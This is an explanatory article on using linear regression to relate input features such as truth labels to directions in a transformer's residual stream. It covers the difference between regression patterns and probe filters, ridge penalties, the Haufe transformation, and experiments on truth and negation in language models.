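# Linear regression between input features and residual stream directions

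## The residual stream, directions and linear regression

Linear regression between input features and residual stream directions is a method in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal computation. Researchers use it to study transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. They collect inputs for which they know some property, such as the birth year of the person a sentence describes, save the vectors the network computes on the way to its output, and fit a linear equation relating the property to the vectors.

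### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it on, so that for a layer with function G

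xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + G(xₗ)

where xₗ is the vector before the layer and xₗ₊₁ the vector after it (attention also takes in the vectors of other tokens, which the formula leaves out). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. Its width, written d, runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

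An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token for one input, so a study has to choose both a layer and a token. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) fed true and false statements one at a time to Meta's LLaMA3-8B and saved the vector of 4,096 numbers at layer 12 for the last token of each statement. They chose the last token because earlier experiments had found information about truth at that token, and layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart at that layer, relative to the spread within each group. Their single-topic sets ranged from 164 statements about animals to 1,496 about cities. Computing activations for all roughly 45,000 statements took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

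Some recent models carry more than one vector per token. *mHC* (2025), from DeepSeek, describes a network with several parallel residual streams and learned mixing between them, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a model family that uses this design. A token's activation is then a matrix of n streams by d numbers. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream. They trained a small four-stream model, zeroed pairs of streams and restored one stream at a time. Streams with similar contents still differed in how much of the model's output they could recover. A researcher studying such a model must therefore choose which stream to regress on, and cannot assume that a result from one stream holds for another.

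### Features and directions

An input feature is a property of the input that a researcher can label without looking inside the network. It can be a number, such as a year, or a category coded as a number, such as +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one.

A direction is a unit vector u in the same d-dimensional space as the activations. The coordinate of an activation a along u is the inner product uᵀa, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A feature's direction can line up with a single entry of the activation vector, but there is little reason to expect this. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The individual entries therefore have no special status, and a search for a feature has to cover combinations of them.

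### Setting up the regression

For a study with n prompts, the activations form the rows of an n-by-d activation matrix A, and the labels form a feature matrix F with n rows and one column per feature. We first centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean, so that the fit describes variation around the average and needs no intercept. AᵀA/n is then the covariance matrix of the activations, a d-by-d table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. For a single feature column f, the vector Aᵀf/n lists the covariance of each coordinate with the feature.

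Least squares chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. It can run in either direction. A forward regression predicts the activations from the feature, A ≈ fpᵀ, and its solution is

p = Aᵀf / (fᵀf)

which is one slope for each of the d coordinates. A backward regression, or regression probe, predicts the feature from the activations, f ≈ Aw, and its solution is

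w = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀf

provided that the inverse exists. The vector p is the pattern and w is the filter. Scaled to length one, each defines a direction, and in general the two directions differ. With several features at once the forward solution becomes (FᵀF)⁻¹FᵀA, a matrix with one row of d slopes per feature.

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of variance in the predicted quantity that the regression accounts for:

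R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

In a forward regression, both sums run over all d coordinates as well as all prompts. The forward and backward R² measure different things and can differ greatly. If one of 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance is an exact copy of the feature, the backward regression has an R² of 1. The forward regression has an R² of only 1/4,096, or about 0.02 per cent, because the feature is uncorrelated with the other 4,095 coordinates.

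With 1,496 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, AᵀA has no inverse. If the activations are otherwise in general position, infinitely many filters fit the labels perfectly, and the same would be true of random labels. A backward R² on the prompts used for fitting is therefore uninformative, so researchers add a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, and compute R² on held-out prompts. This R² can fall below zero if the regression does worse than guessing the mean. The forward regression doesn't have this problem with its inverse because it estimates one slope per feature and coordinate from all 1,496 prompts, though its slopes still have sampling error.

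Bürger and colleagues ran a forward regression with two features. One was the truth label τ, equal to +1 or −1. The other was the product τp, where p here stands for polarity: +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They modelled each activation as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

with μ the mean activation for the statement's topic, and solved for the two vectors by ordinary least squares. The vector t_G points from false to true whatever the wording, while t_P reverses when the statement contains a "not". The set-up also accounts for an older puzzle, the failure of truth classifiers fitted to affirmative statements when other researchers tried them on negated ones. On affirmative statements alone the columns τ and τp are identical, so the data can determine only the sum t_G + t_P. Which directions a regression can tell apart depends on the prompts as much as on the model.

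### Correlation, decodability and use

Fits of this kind support claims of very different strength, and the literature often conflates them. The weakest claim is that a feature correlates with the activations, meaning that the average activation shifts when the feature changes. A forward regression measures this shift directly, but a reliable shift may still be tiny.

Linear decodability is the stronger condition that some weighted sum of the coordinates predicts the feature with useful accuracy on inputs not used in the fit. Regression probes test this for numerical features. For categories, researchers mostly use a classifier probe, a linear classifier (usually logistic regression) trained to predict the category from the activation without changing the model.

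Unlike the other two claims, the claim of causal use is about the model's output. It holds if changing the feature's representation changes that output. One test is the interchange intervention, which replaces an activation's coordinate along a direction with the value from another input and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Another is ablation, which removes a direction's contribution or fixes it at a constant and measures the change in output.

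Probes can easily decode properties that a network does not use. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, cite an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues on synthetic data, in which probes could decode a property inserted at random into half of the inputs, so successful decoding did not show that the property mattered to the task. Probes can even decode information from an untrained network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits and found that its random layers cut the probes' error from 8 to 2 per cent.

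Interventions can supply the missing evidence. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, paired positive with negative phrases from film reviews and swapped the coordinate along a single direction in Pythia-1.4b, a small open model. At the best layer, the swap reversed the model's prediction in 53.5 per cent of cases, against 0.6 per cent for a random direction. But they had optimised that direction for its effect on the output. The direction from a logistic regression probe reversed only 16.8 per cent. A positive result also does not establish the mechanism. Ivanova and colleagues note that deleting part-of-speech information from an early layer will hurt a model even if the model processes parts of speech several layers later.

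### Why researchers use linear methods

Part of the reason for using linear regression is an empirical conjecture called the linear representation hypothesis. In Tigges and colleagues' version, models tend to extract properties of the input and represent them as directions in activation space. A linear fit is the proper tool for finding a feature represented this way, but a single direction will miss part of a feature that lies along a curve or needs several directions.

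Another argument for a linear reader is that it can compute much less on its own than a flexible one, which may compute a feature that the network has never made explicit. In *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011) point out that a powerful nonlinear classifier might tell faces from houses using activity in the retina, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that the retina represents faces and houses as categories. Some researchers add that linear readout imitates what the next stage of the network can easily extract. Ivanova and colleagues accept this only as a rough proxy, because nearly all transformations from one layer to the next are nonlinear.

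Elhage and colleagues made a stronger claim based on the architecture. They wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure", since each layer starts by applying a linear map to the stream and ends by adding another linear map's output back to it. They worked mainly with toy models that had attention but no MLPs, and they set aside layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block.

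The computer scientist John Hewitt disputes the inference in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He grants that a late activation is a sum of the outputs of earlier layers, but those outputs depend on one another. Adding a vector v to the stream at one layer does not simply add v, or some simple function of v, to the stream at later layers, because every later layer receives a different input and returns a different output, through the MLP's nonlinearity, the normalisation, and attention to other tokens. Hewitt also remarks that a network with no residual connections is "linear" in the same empty sense, since its activation is a sum of layer outputs with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on the rest. He concludes that methods which add or read out directions need to be justified by their own results.

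Hewitt's objection is sound, but it weakens the case for regression less than one might fear. A forward regression at layer 12 assumes that the average activation at layer 12 changes roughly in proportion to the feature. This assumption can hold even if layer 12 is not a linear function of layer 11, and it can be tested on held-out data. The objection does mean that a good fit does not predict how the output will respond when someone moves the activation along the fitted direction.

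### Origins in neuroscience

Neuroscientists used both directions of regression before machine learning researchers did. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity in small volumes of tissue called voxels, an encoding model predicts activity from the stimulus and a decoding model predicts the stimulus from activity. Naselaris and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Kay and co-workers showed people grey-scale photographs, computed features of each picture (the strength of small wave patterns at many positions, orientations and scales), and used linear regression to predict each voxel's activity from those features. The computation of features from pictures was nonlinear and fixed in advance, so only the linear map from features to activity had to be fitted. Language model studies divide the work similarly when a person supplies the label "true" and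 the regression fits the relationship between that label and the model's activations.

Recordings from individual neurons introduced the idea of a direction. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to judge either the motion or the colour of a field of dots, depending on a cue. They analysed 388 single-neuron recordings and 1,014 recordings that mixed several neurons. Because individual neurons responded to several task variables at once, they regressed each unit's firing rate on the monkey's choice, the motion, the colour and the context. They treated the coefficients for one variable across all units as a vector, which defines an axis in the space of population activity. In the terms above, this vector is the pattern of a forward regression. To reduce noise, they then kept only its projection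 onto the 12 leading principal components, the combinations of units with the most variance, and finally made the four axes orthogonal.

Along these axes, colour and motion signals were both present in prefrontal cortex even when the task made one of them irrelevant, which counted against the theory that the brain filters out irrelevant input earlier. In the second monkey, the coefficients for colour and choice were strongly correlated, so once the two axes had been made orthogonal, the colour axis explained only a small part of the variance. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, later found that the code for these variables takes up several dimensions and changes over time, so using one fixed axis per variable is a simplification. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive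 tasks* raises the objection about causal use for neural representations, arguing that methods that look for correlation with task variables leave it uncertain whether the representations they uncover drive behaviour at all.

Several groups applied probing to artificial networks in 2016. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes at many points in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the error fell almost steadily, from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent at the last residual block. Deeper layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the picture itself, so the error fell because the categories became easier to separate linearly. Later work on language models also mostly predicted features from activations. Ivanova and colleagues observed in 2021 that the vast majority of probes for artificial networks were decoders of this kind. They urged researchers to also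 fit encoders, which predict activations from features, because two sets of features may be equally decodable while one explains far more of the activations.

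## Why predicting activations and predicting features give different directions

The forward and backward regressions use the same covariances but give different directions because they minimise different errors. The forward regression fits each coordinate of the activation separately, regardless of how the coordinates vary together. The backward regression fits the weights on all the coordinates jointly, so a coordinate can receive weight because it varies with the feature or because it helps cancel variation unrelated to the feature.

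### The two solutions

Take a single feature f and centred activations a with covariance matrix Σ. Let c stand for the covariance vector cov(a, f). The forward regression looks for the vector p that makes the average of |a − fp|² as small as possible. Written out, this average is

E|a|² − 2pᵀc + var(f)·pᵀp

and its derivative with respect to p is zero at the pattern

p = c / var(f)

The backward regression looks for the vector w that minimises the average of (f − wᵀa)², which is

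var(f) − 2wᵀc + wᵀΣw

Here the derivative is zero when Σw = c, which gives the filter

w = Σ⁻¹c

provided that Σ has an inverse. These are the matrix solutions Aᵀf/(fᵀf) and (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀf with averages in place of sums. Apart from their length, the two vectors differ only by the factor Σ⁻¹.

The effect of this factor is easiest to see along the principal components of the activations, which are the eigenvectors of Σ and are uncorrelated with each other. If the activation has variance sᵢ along component i and covariance cᵢ with the feature, the pattern's entry for that component is proportional to cᵢ and the filter's entry is cᵢ/sᵢ. Suppose two components have the same covariance with the feature but variances of 100 and 1. The pattern has equal entries for both, while the filter gives the second 100 times the weight of the first, because a shift of a given size is much easier to detect where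 the activation otherwise varies little.

The two directions coincide when c lies along a single principal component, or within a group of components that have equal variance. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a stricter condition, that Σ must be isotropic (equal variance in every direction). Isotropy is necessary for the directions to coincide for every possible feature, but the weaker condition is enough for one particular feature.

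The angle between the two directions is below 90 degrees if the feature is linearly predictable at all, because wᵀp = cᵀΣ⁻¹c/var(f), which equals the R² of the backward regression. But the angle can get close to 90 degrees. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance among the components, the cosine of the angle can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ). With κ = 100, the angle can reach 79 degrees.

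### A two-coordinate example

Consider an activation with only two coordinates,

a = (f + n, n)

where f is the feature and n is something else that moves the activation, such as the length of the sentence. Both have variance 1 and they are independent. The first coordinate then has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Only the first coordinate covaries with the feature, so c = (1, 0).

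The pattern is therefore (1, 0). For the filter, the inverse of Σ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and multiplying it by c gives (1, −1). The two directions are 45 degrees apart. The pattern is the change in the activation when f rises by one unit and n stays the same. The filter subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives (f + n) − n = f, so its R² is 1. The coordinate along the pattern is f + n, which on its own accounts for only half of the variance in f.

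Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, analyse the same geometry and call n the distractor, meaning variation in the data that contains no information about the feature. Here the distractor moves the activation along (1, 1), so a filter that removes it completely must be at right angles to (1, 1). In two dimensions, the distractor alone therefore determines the filter's direction, and changing the signal's direction changes only the filter's length or sign. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, many directions are at right angles to any one distractor. With a few strong distractors and little other noise, the filter approaches the part of the signal direction that is at right angles to all of them.

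If the only other variation is isotropic noise, no choice of weights can cancel it, and the filter lines up with the signal. Kindermans and colleagues tested which case applies to individual neurons in VGG16, an image classifier. A direction learned from the data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than the neuron's own weight vector did. They concluded that the network operates largely in the presence of distractors.

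### What a large filter weight does not show

In the example, the filter gives both coordinates weights of the same size, although the second contains no information about f. Shrinking the second coordinate increases its weight without limit. If a = (f + n, n/10), the filter becomes (1, −10), because n/10 must be multiplied by 10 before it can be subtracted to cancel n. The second coordinate's weight is now ten times the size of the first's, and the filter is 84 degrees from the pattern.

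The opposite error is also possible, because the filter can give zero weight to a coordinate that varies with the feature. With a = (f, f + n), the filter is (1, 0), since the first coordinate already gives f exactly. The pattern is (1, 1), since both coordinates vary equally with the feature.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) brought this problem to neuroscientists' attention in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. At the time, neuroscientists often read a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain represents something. The paper imagines a surgeon who relies on such a map to decide which tissue to cut, and who might both remove the wrong area and miss the right one. In one of its examples, two classes have means of +1.5 and −1.5 on one measurement channel and identical means on a second, and the noise in the two channels is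 negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, even though the second channel's correlation with the class label is only 0.04. Using the second channel raises the correlation of the classifier's output with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. Haufe and colleagues argue that one can infer from two nonzero weights only that the signal is present in at least one of the channels.

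Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use the statistical term "suppressor variable" for an input that improves a prediction without depending on the target. A model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region may also need a recording from an unaffected region only to subtract the noise. Common explanation methods would then highlight both regions.

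A suppressor can also be a measurement from an earlier time. Haufe and colleagues point out that a classifier may put a large weight on brain activity from before a stimulus, using it as a baseline for the activity afterwards. The same could happen with a language model if a researcher fitted one probe to the activations of two tokens, one before an informative word and one after it. In a model whose attention only reaches backwards, the earlier activation cannot contain information about the informative word, but the probe could still give it a large weight. A ranking of residual stream coordinates, tokens or layers by the size of their probe weights is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores a feature.

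### Converting one direction into the other

Because Σw = c, multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the direction of the pattern. In the two-coordinate example, Σ times (1, −1) is (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues derived a general version for several features at once, which is now widely known as the Haufe transformation:

P = Σ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

The columns of W are the filters, the columns of P are the corresponding patterns, and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the filters' outputs. With a single feature, the converted vector is Σw divided by the variance of wᵀa. For an unpenalised least-squares filter, that variance is R²·var(f), so the converted vector has the same direction as the forward regression's pattern but is longer by a factor of 1/R². Dividing Σw by var(f) instead gives how far the activation moves per unit of the feature.

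Converting a probe's weights (the filter) into a pattern also requires the covariance matrix of the activations. The same filter is compatible with many patterns, so a probe published without its activations is not enough to determine the pattern.

When a filter is fitted with a penalty, Σw generally points in a different direction from the covariance between the activations and the feature. Σw is the covariance between the activations and the filter's prediction of the feature, and the two directions match only in special cases, such as unpenalised least squares. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* points out this difference for a model that predicts age from brain connectivity, where the transformation turns the model's weights into covariances with predicted age rather than actual age. Gjølbye and colleagues prefer the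 covariance with the prediction because they want to explain what a model does, not what is true of the task. In a study of a residual stream, the probe is only a tool, so the covariance with the actual label is usually the relevant one.

In the two-coordinate example, a ridge penalty of λ = 1 gives the filter the direction (2, −1). Multiplying this by Σ gives (3, 1), which is 18 degrees away from the pattern. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which applies the transformation to magnetic recordings of brain activity, lists regularisation among the factors that can alter even the sign of the converted values, and uses only their magnitudes. Anyone who has labels can avoid the problem by computing c directly, which takes less work than fitting the probe. The conversion is mainly useful for a probe that someone else has trained, because estimating Σ requires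 activations but no labels.

### Binary labels and the difference of means

For a feature with two values, the pattern is a very simple quantity. Code the label as 1 for a share π of the prompts and 0 for the rest, and let Δ be the mean activation of the first group minus the mean of the second. Then

cov(a, f) = π(1 − π)Δ  and  var(f) = π(1 − π)

so the pattern is exactly Δ. With labels of +1 and −1 it is Δ/2. The size of the groups cancels out, which means that an unbalanced dataset does not by itself tilt the direction. When interpretability researchers subtract the mean activation on false statements from the mean on true ones, they are running a forward regression, whether or not they describe it that way.

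The corresponding filter is Σ⁻¹Δ. This is also the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that finds the projection with the most variance between groups relative to the variance within them. Fisher's formula uses the covariance within the groups, while Σ is the covariance of all the activations together. The two matrices differ by a multiple of ΔΔᵀ, which changes the length of the solution but not its direction.

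### The ridge path between filter and pattern

Ridge regression connects the two directions. It adds λ|w|² to the average squared error of the backward regression, and the solution becomes

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹c

where I is the identity matrix. (If the loss is a sum over n prompts and not an average, the equivalent penalty is nλ.) At λ = 0 this is the filter. As λ grows, λI dominates Σ and the solution approaches c/λ, a very short vector that points along the pattern. In the two-coordinate example, the direction is (1 + λ, −1) for every value of λ:

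| λ | Direction | Angle from the pattern | Share of the variance of f predicted along it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 45° | 100% |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 27° | 80% |
| 3 | (4, −1) | 14° | 64% |
| 9 | (10, −1) | 6° | 55% |
| ∞ | (1, 0) | 0° | 50% |

The shares are calculated after refitting the slope for the chosen direction, so they measure the direction and not the shrinkage. Prediction gets steadily worse along the path in this example because it has no sampling error. With real activations and a limited number of prompts, some penalty usually improves prediction on held-out data.

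The penalty affects each principal component differently. Along component i, the solution has the entry cᵢ/(sᵢ + λ). Components whose variance sᵢ is much larger than λ keep nearly the same weights as in the filter, while those whose variance is much smaller have weights nearly proportional to cᵢ, as in the pattern. A ridge probe with a moderate λ is thus a hybrid of the two. Probes fit to the same activations with different penalties can have noticeably different directions, so a ridge probe's direction is hard to interpret without its λ.

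Jung (2016), in *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction*, places this path in a longer one. For a unit direction v, let V(v) be the variance of the activations along v, and R²(v) the share of the feature's variance that the coordinate along v predicts. In the notation of Fel and colleagues, the family consists of the directions that maximise

R²(v) · V(v)^γ

for different values of γ. With γ = 0 only prediction counts, and the answer is the filter. With γ = 1 the product equals (vᵀc)²/var(f), which is largest when v points along c, so the answer is the pattern. As γ goes to infinity only variance counts, and the direction turns towards the first principal component, which ignores the label. For two groups, Jung shows that every direction between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is also a ridge solution for some λ. When he used cross-validation to choose γ for classification on real datasets,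 it picked values between 0.2 and 2.19, so even for classification the best direction was not the pure filter.

So the difference of means is also the direction that best combines predicting the label with accounting for much of the activation's variation. A filter doesn't have to account for that variation, and may predict the label almost perfectly from a coordinate that barely varies.

### Tests with known concept directions

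In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of direction in image classifiers. They studied concept activation vectors, directions that should point from the activations of images without a concept to the activations of images with it. Researchers usually find these vectors by training a linear classifier, most often a support vector machine (SVM), and taking its weight vector, which is a filter. Pahde and colleagues proposed using the pattern instead.

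They began with two-dimensional toy data in which the concept shifted the points along the horizontal axis and random noise moved them in both dimensions. In one experiment they multiplied all horizontal values by 1,000. The difference between the class means grew by the same factor and still pointed along the horizontal axis. The horizontal weight of a logistic regression shrank by a factor of 1,000, so the small vertical weight from sampling noise could dominate the direction.

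In general, if an invertible matrix M transforms all the activations, the pattern p becomes Mp and the filter w becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀw. If M is a rotation, these two matrices are equal, so the angle between pattern and filter stays the same. Stretching generally changes the angle. A researcher who standardises each coordinate before fitting therefore has to convert the two differently to return to the original units, dividing the filter's entries by the standard deviations and multiplying the pattern's entries by them.

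In the other toy experiment, they added a distractor and varied its angle to the concept. The pattern stayed on the concept's axis at every angle. The filter turned away from that axis except when the distractor was parallel or at right angles to the concept. In those two cases, the concept's axis is a principal component. With the distractor at 45 degrees and little other noise, their formula gives a filter almost 45 degrees from the concept's axis, as in the example of (f + n, n).

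The true direction of a concept in a trained network is normally unknown, so Pahde and colleagues built datasets in which they could add or remove a concept. They added a timestamp to 1 per cent of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset, and brightened 20 per cent of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone-age dataset. Their third dataset contained ten classes of synthetic birds, with each class defined by a single body part such as the beak or the wings. They made pairs of images with and without the concept, took the difference between the two activations as the true direction for that image, and measured its cosine similarity with each fitted vector.

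The patterns were significantly better aligned with the true direction than the SVM filters across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and all three datasets. The filters, however, were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations before fitting improved the filters' alignment, but the patterns were still better aligned.

The alignment measure favours patterns to some extent, because it defines the true direction as a difference between activations, and a difference of class means estimates the average of such differences. The result is still informative for anyone who wants to know how an activation changes when a concept appears, which is what the measure captures, but it is less relevant to someone who only wants to detect the concept.

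Pahde and colleagues also tested how the choice affects later analyses. One of these, TCAV, measures the share of images for which a small step along the concept vector would raise the network's score for a class. A share of 0.5 indicates that the concept has no influence. In a toy model built to ignore the concept, the pattern always led to the correct conclusion, whereas the sensitivity measured with the filter depended on the angle of the distractor. On the synthetic birds, where the networks had to rely on the defining part, patterns gave the maximum possible sensitivity in all three networks tested, while filters did so only in ResNet18.

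They also fine-tuned the networks to stop relying on the added artefacts, by penalising sensitivity along the fitted vector. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the image's influence on the output, as measured by an attribution method, fell from 62 to 26 per cent with the pattern, but no lower than 54 per cent with any filter. The pattern sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images. In ResNet18, it raised accuracy on images that all had a timestamp from 54 to 73 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the best filter, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84 to 76 per cent. The filters kept accuracy on clean images at 82 per cent or more.

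These are image classifiers, and most of the comparisons involve concepts that the researchers inserted. The same algebra applies to a language model's residual stream, but the size of the gap may differ because it depends on the covariance of the activations.

### Reading and writing

Which direction to use depends on whether the aim is to read the feature or to write it. Reading means estimating the feature from an activation, for instance to monitor a model for signs of a false statement. The filter is better for this, with a penalty chosen on held-out prompts. Pahde and colleagues also recommend filters for applications that need to detect whether a concept is present.

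Writing means changing an activation to what it would have been if the feature had been different, which requires moving it along the pattern. In the two-coordinate example, moving the activation along the filter would also change the coordinate that holds n, which the feature does not affect.

The pattern is also the direction to use when testing whether a later part of the model responds to the feature. If a component reads the activation through a weight vector r, a change of δ in the feature moves the activation by δp and changes the component's input by δ·rᵀp. Fel and colleagues conclude that a linear readout is insensitive to a concept exactly when it is at right angles to the pattern. Being at right angles to the filter does not guarantee insensitivity. A component that reads only the second coordinate of (f + n, n), with r = (0, 1), receives n and no information about f. Its inner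 product with the pattern is 0, but its inner product with the filter is −1, which could mislead a researcher into thinking the component reads the feature.

Fel and colleagues extend the distinction to sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from activations without labels. Each dictionary entry has an encoder vector, which acts as a filter by computing the entry's strength from the activation, and a decoder vector, which acts as a pattern by adding the entry back when the network reconstructs the activation. They recommend using the encoder vector to detect a concept and the decoder vector to specify its direction.

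### What the pattern assumes

The pattern describes the effect of changing the feature only if certain conditions hold. To state them, Fel and colleagues write the activation a as the sum of one concept f times its direction v, another concept times its own direction, and noise. If f is independent of the other concept and the noise, then cov(a, f) = var(f)·v and the forward regression recovers v, whatever the covariance of the noise.

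This model assumes the effect is linear, meaning that each additional unit of the feature moves the activation by the same vector. If the effect is nonlinear, the pattern is only an average slope and can miss a large effect entirely. For example, if a = (f, f²) and f is normally distributed around zero, the second coordinate is uncorrelated with f, so the pattern is (1, 0) even though f determines both coordinates. A binary label avoids this problem because two means always lie on a line. But the difference between those means can still hide an effect that varies with context, such as the component of the truth signal that Bürger and colleagues found to reverse in negated statements.

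The other condition is that the feature must be uncorrelated with whatever else affects the activation, and the pattern is more sensitive than the filter to violations of this condition. Suppose that f and n in the two-coordinate example have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the true statements in the dataset also tend to be longer. The covariance of the activation with f is then (1.5, 0.5), and the pattern is 18 degrees away from (1, 0) because it includes part of the effect of length. The filter is still (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives f whatever their correlation.

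In such a dataset the pattern correctly measures how the average activation differs between prompts with high and low values of the feature, but not what would happen if the feature changed alone. Fel and colleagues therefore estimate directions from balanced sets of contrasting examples, in which the concept varies independently of the rest. For language prompts, this means using each template, topic and length equally often with each value of the feature. If balancing is impossible but the confounder has a label, adding that label to the forward regression as another column can separate the two effects, as long as the feature and the confounder do not always occur together.

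## Predicting activations from input features

Computing a forward regression takes a single line of code. Most of the work is in choosing the prompts and the features.

### The procedure

A study first has to fix a token and a layer. Most studies read the last token, because in a model whose attention only reaches backwards it is the one position that can draw on the whole prompt. It helps if this token is the same in every prompt. The independent researcher Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". With a full stop at the end, both sentences have the same last token, so any difference between the two activations must come from the earlier words. Without the full stop, the last token is the word that differs. A truth direction then separated true from false sentences slightly better than chance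 even in the embeddings, before any layer had computed anything. The average AUROC across six models was 0.534. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed order.)

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to relying on the last token because the model may not carry the information to the end of the sentence. They prefer to use the activation at the word that determines whether the statement is true. Researchers who do this should use each such word equally often in true and false statements. Otherwise, the regression may find a direction for the word, which they could mistake for a truth direction.

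Choosing the layer where the feature separates the activations best makes the result look better than it is. Vicidomini measured this effect by randomly swapping the labels within 45 sentence pairs and repeating the whole analysis 200 times, including the search through 29 layers. With the random labels, the best layer still averaged an AUROC of 0.588 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.938 for the real labels. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on separate prompts or by reporting results for every layer.

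The next step is to list the features of interest and the nuisance variables, which are other properties that might affect the activations, such as topic, template, length and particular words. With a few categorical features, the simplest way to balance the prompts is to include every combination equally often. For example, a study of truth and negation would include four versions of each fact: true and false, with and without "not".

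Some nuisance variables have too many values to give each one its own column in the regression. A researcher can instead write a group of versions of each prompt that differ only in the features of interest, and subtract each group's mean from both its activations and its feature values. This gives the same coefficients for those features as adding a column for every group.

A numerical or two-valued feature needs one column. A category with m values needs m − 1, because m indicator columns (a "one-hot" code, with a 1 for the value that applies and 0 elsewhere) always add up to 1 and so duplicate the intercept. If one value serves as the reference, each coefficient vector is the difference between the mean activation for its value and the mean for the reference, after adjusting for the other columns. Changing the reference changes all of these vectors, so the arrangement of the fitted means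 is more informative than any single coefficient vector.

The fit is P = (FᵀF)⁻¹FᵀA, as before. The original length of each row is worth keeping along with its direction, because the length measures the size of the feature's effect. A fair test of the fit uses whole topics or templates left out of the regression, because prompts built from the same template are too similar to count as new data.

Finally, the residuals A − FP contain the part of the activations that the listed features don't explain. They have zero covariance with every column in the regression, so plotting them against a fitted feature can reveal a nonlinear relationship but not a linear one. A more useful plot shows the prompts along the principal components of the residuals, coloured by features that are not yet in the model. If a pattern appears, the researcher adds a column for that feature and repeats the fit, ideally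 testing the new column on fresh prompts.

### Truth and polarity

The truth study by Bürger and colleagues follows most of these steps. They took six sets of affirmative statements, on cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols, animals, inventors and general science, and inserted "not" into every statement to make six negated sets. "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" is false, for instance, and its negation is true. To stop the largest topic from dominating, they used the same number of statements from each set. They then fitted the equation introduced earlier,

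a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

with truth τ and polarity p coded ±1.

The equation has a column for the product τp but none for p itself. It does not need one because μ is the mean of a single set and each set has only one polarity, so μ already includes any shift that the word "not" causes in true and false statements alike. A researcher who used one mean for both the affirmative and negated versions of a topic should add p as a third column.

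Half the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements is t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. So t_G is the average of these two truth directions, and t_P is half the difference between them.

Bürger and colleagues tested the directions by leaving out one topic at a time, along with its negated version, and fitting on the rest. On the held-out topics, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC close to 1 for both polarities. The AUROC of t_P was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones, as the model predicts for a direction that reverses under negation. Across all topics and both polarities, t_G had an AUROC of 0.98.

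Some statements, such as the numerical comparison "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", fit neither polarity. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false comparisons of this kind separated along t_G but not t_P, as if p were zero in the equation. This was one reason to describe the data with t_G and t_P rather than a separate truth direction for each polarity.

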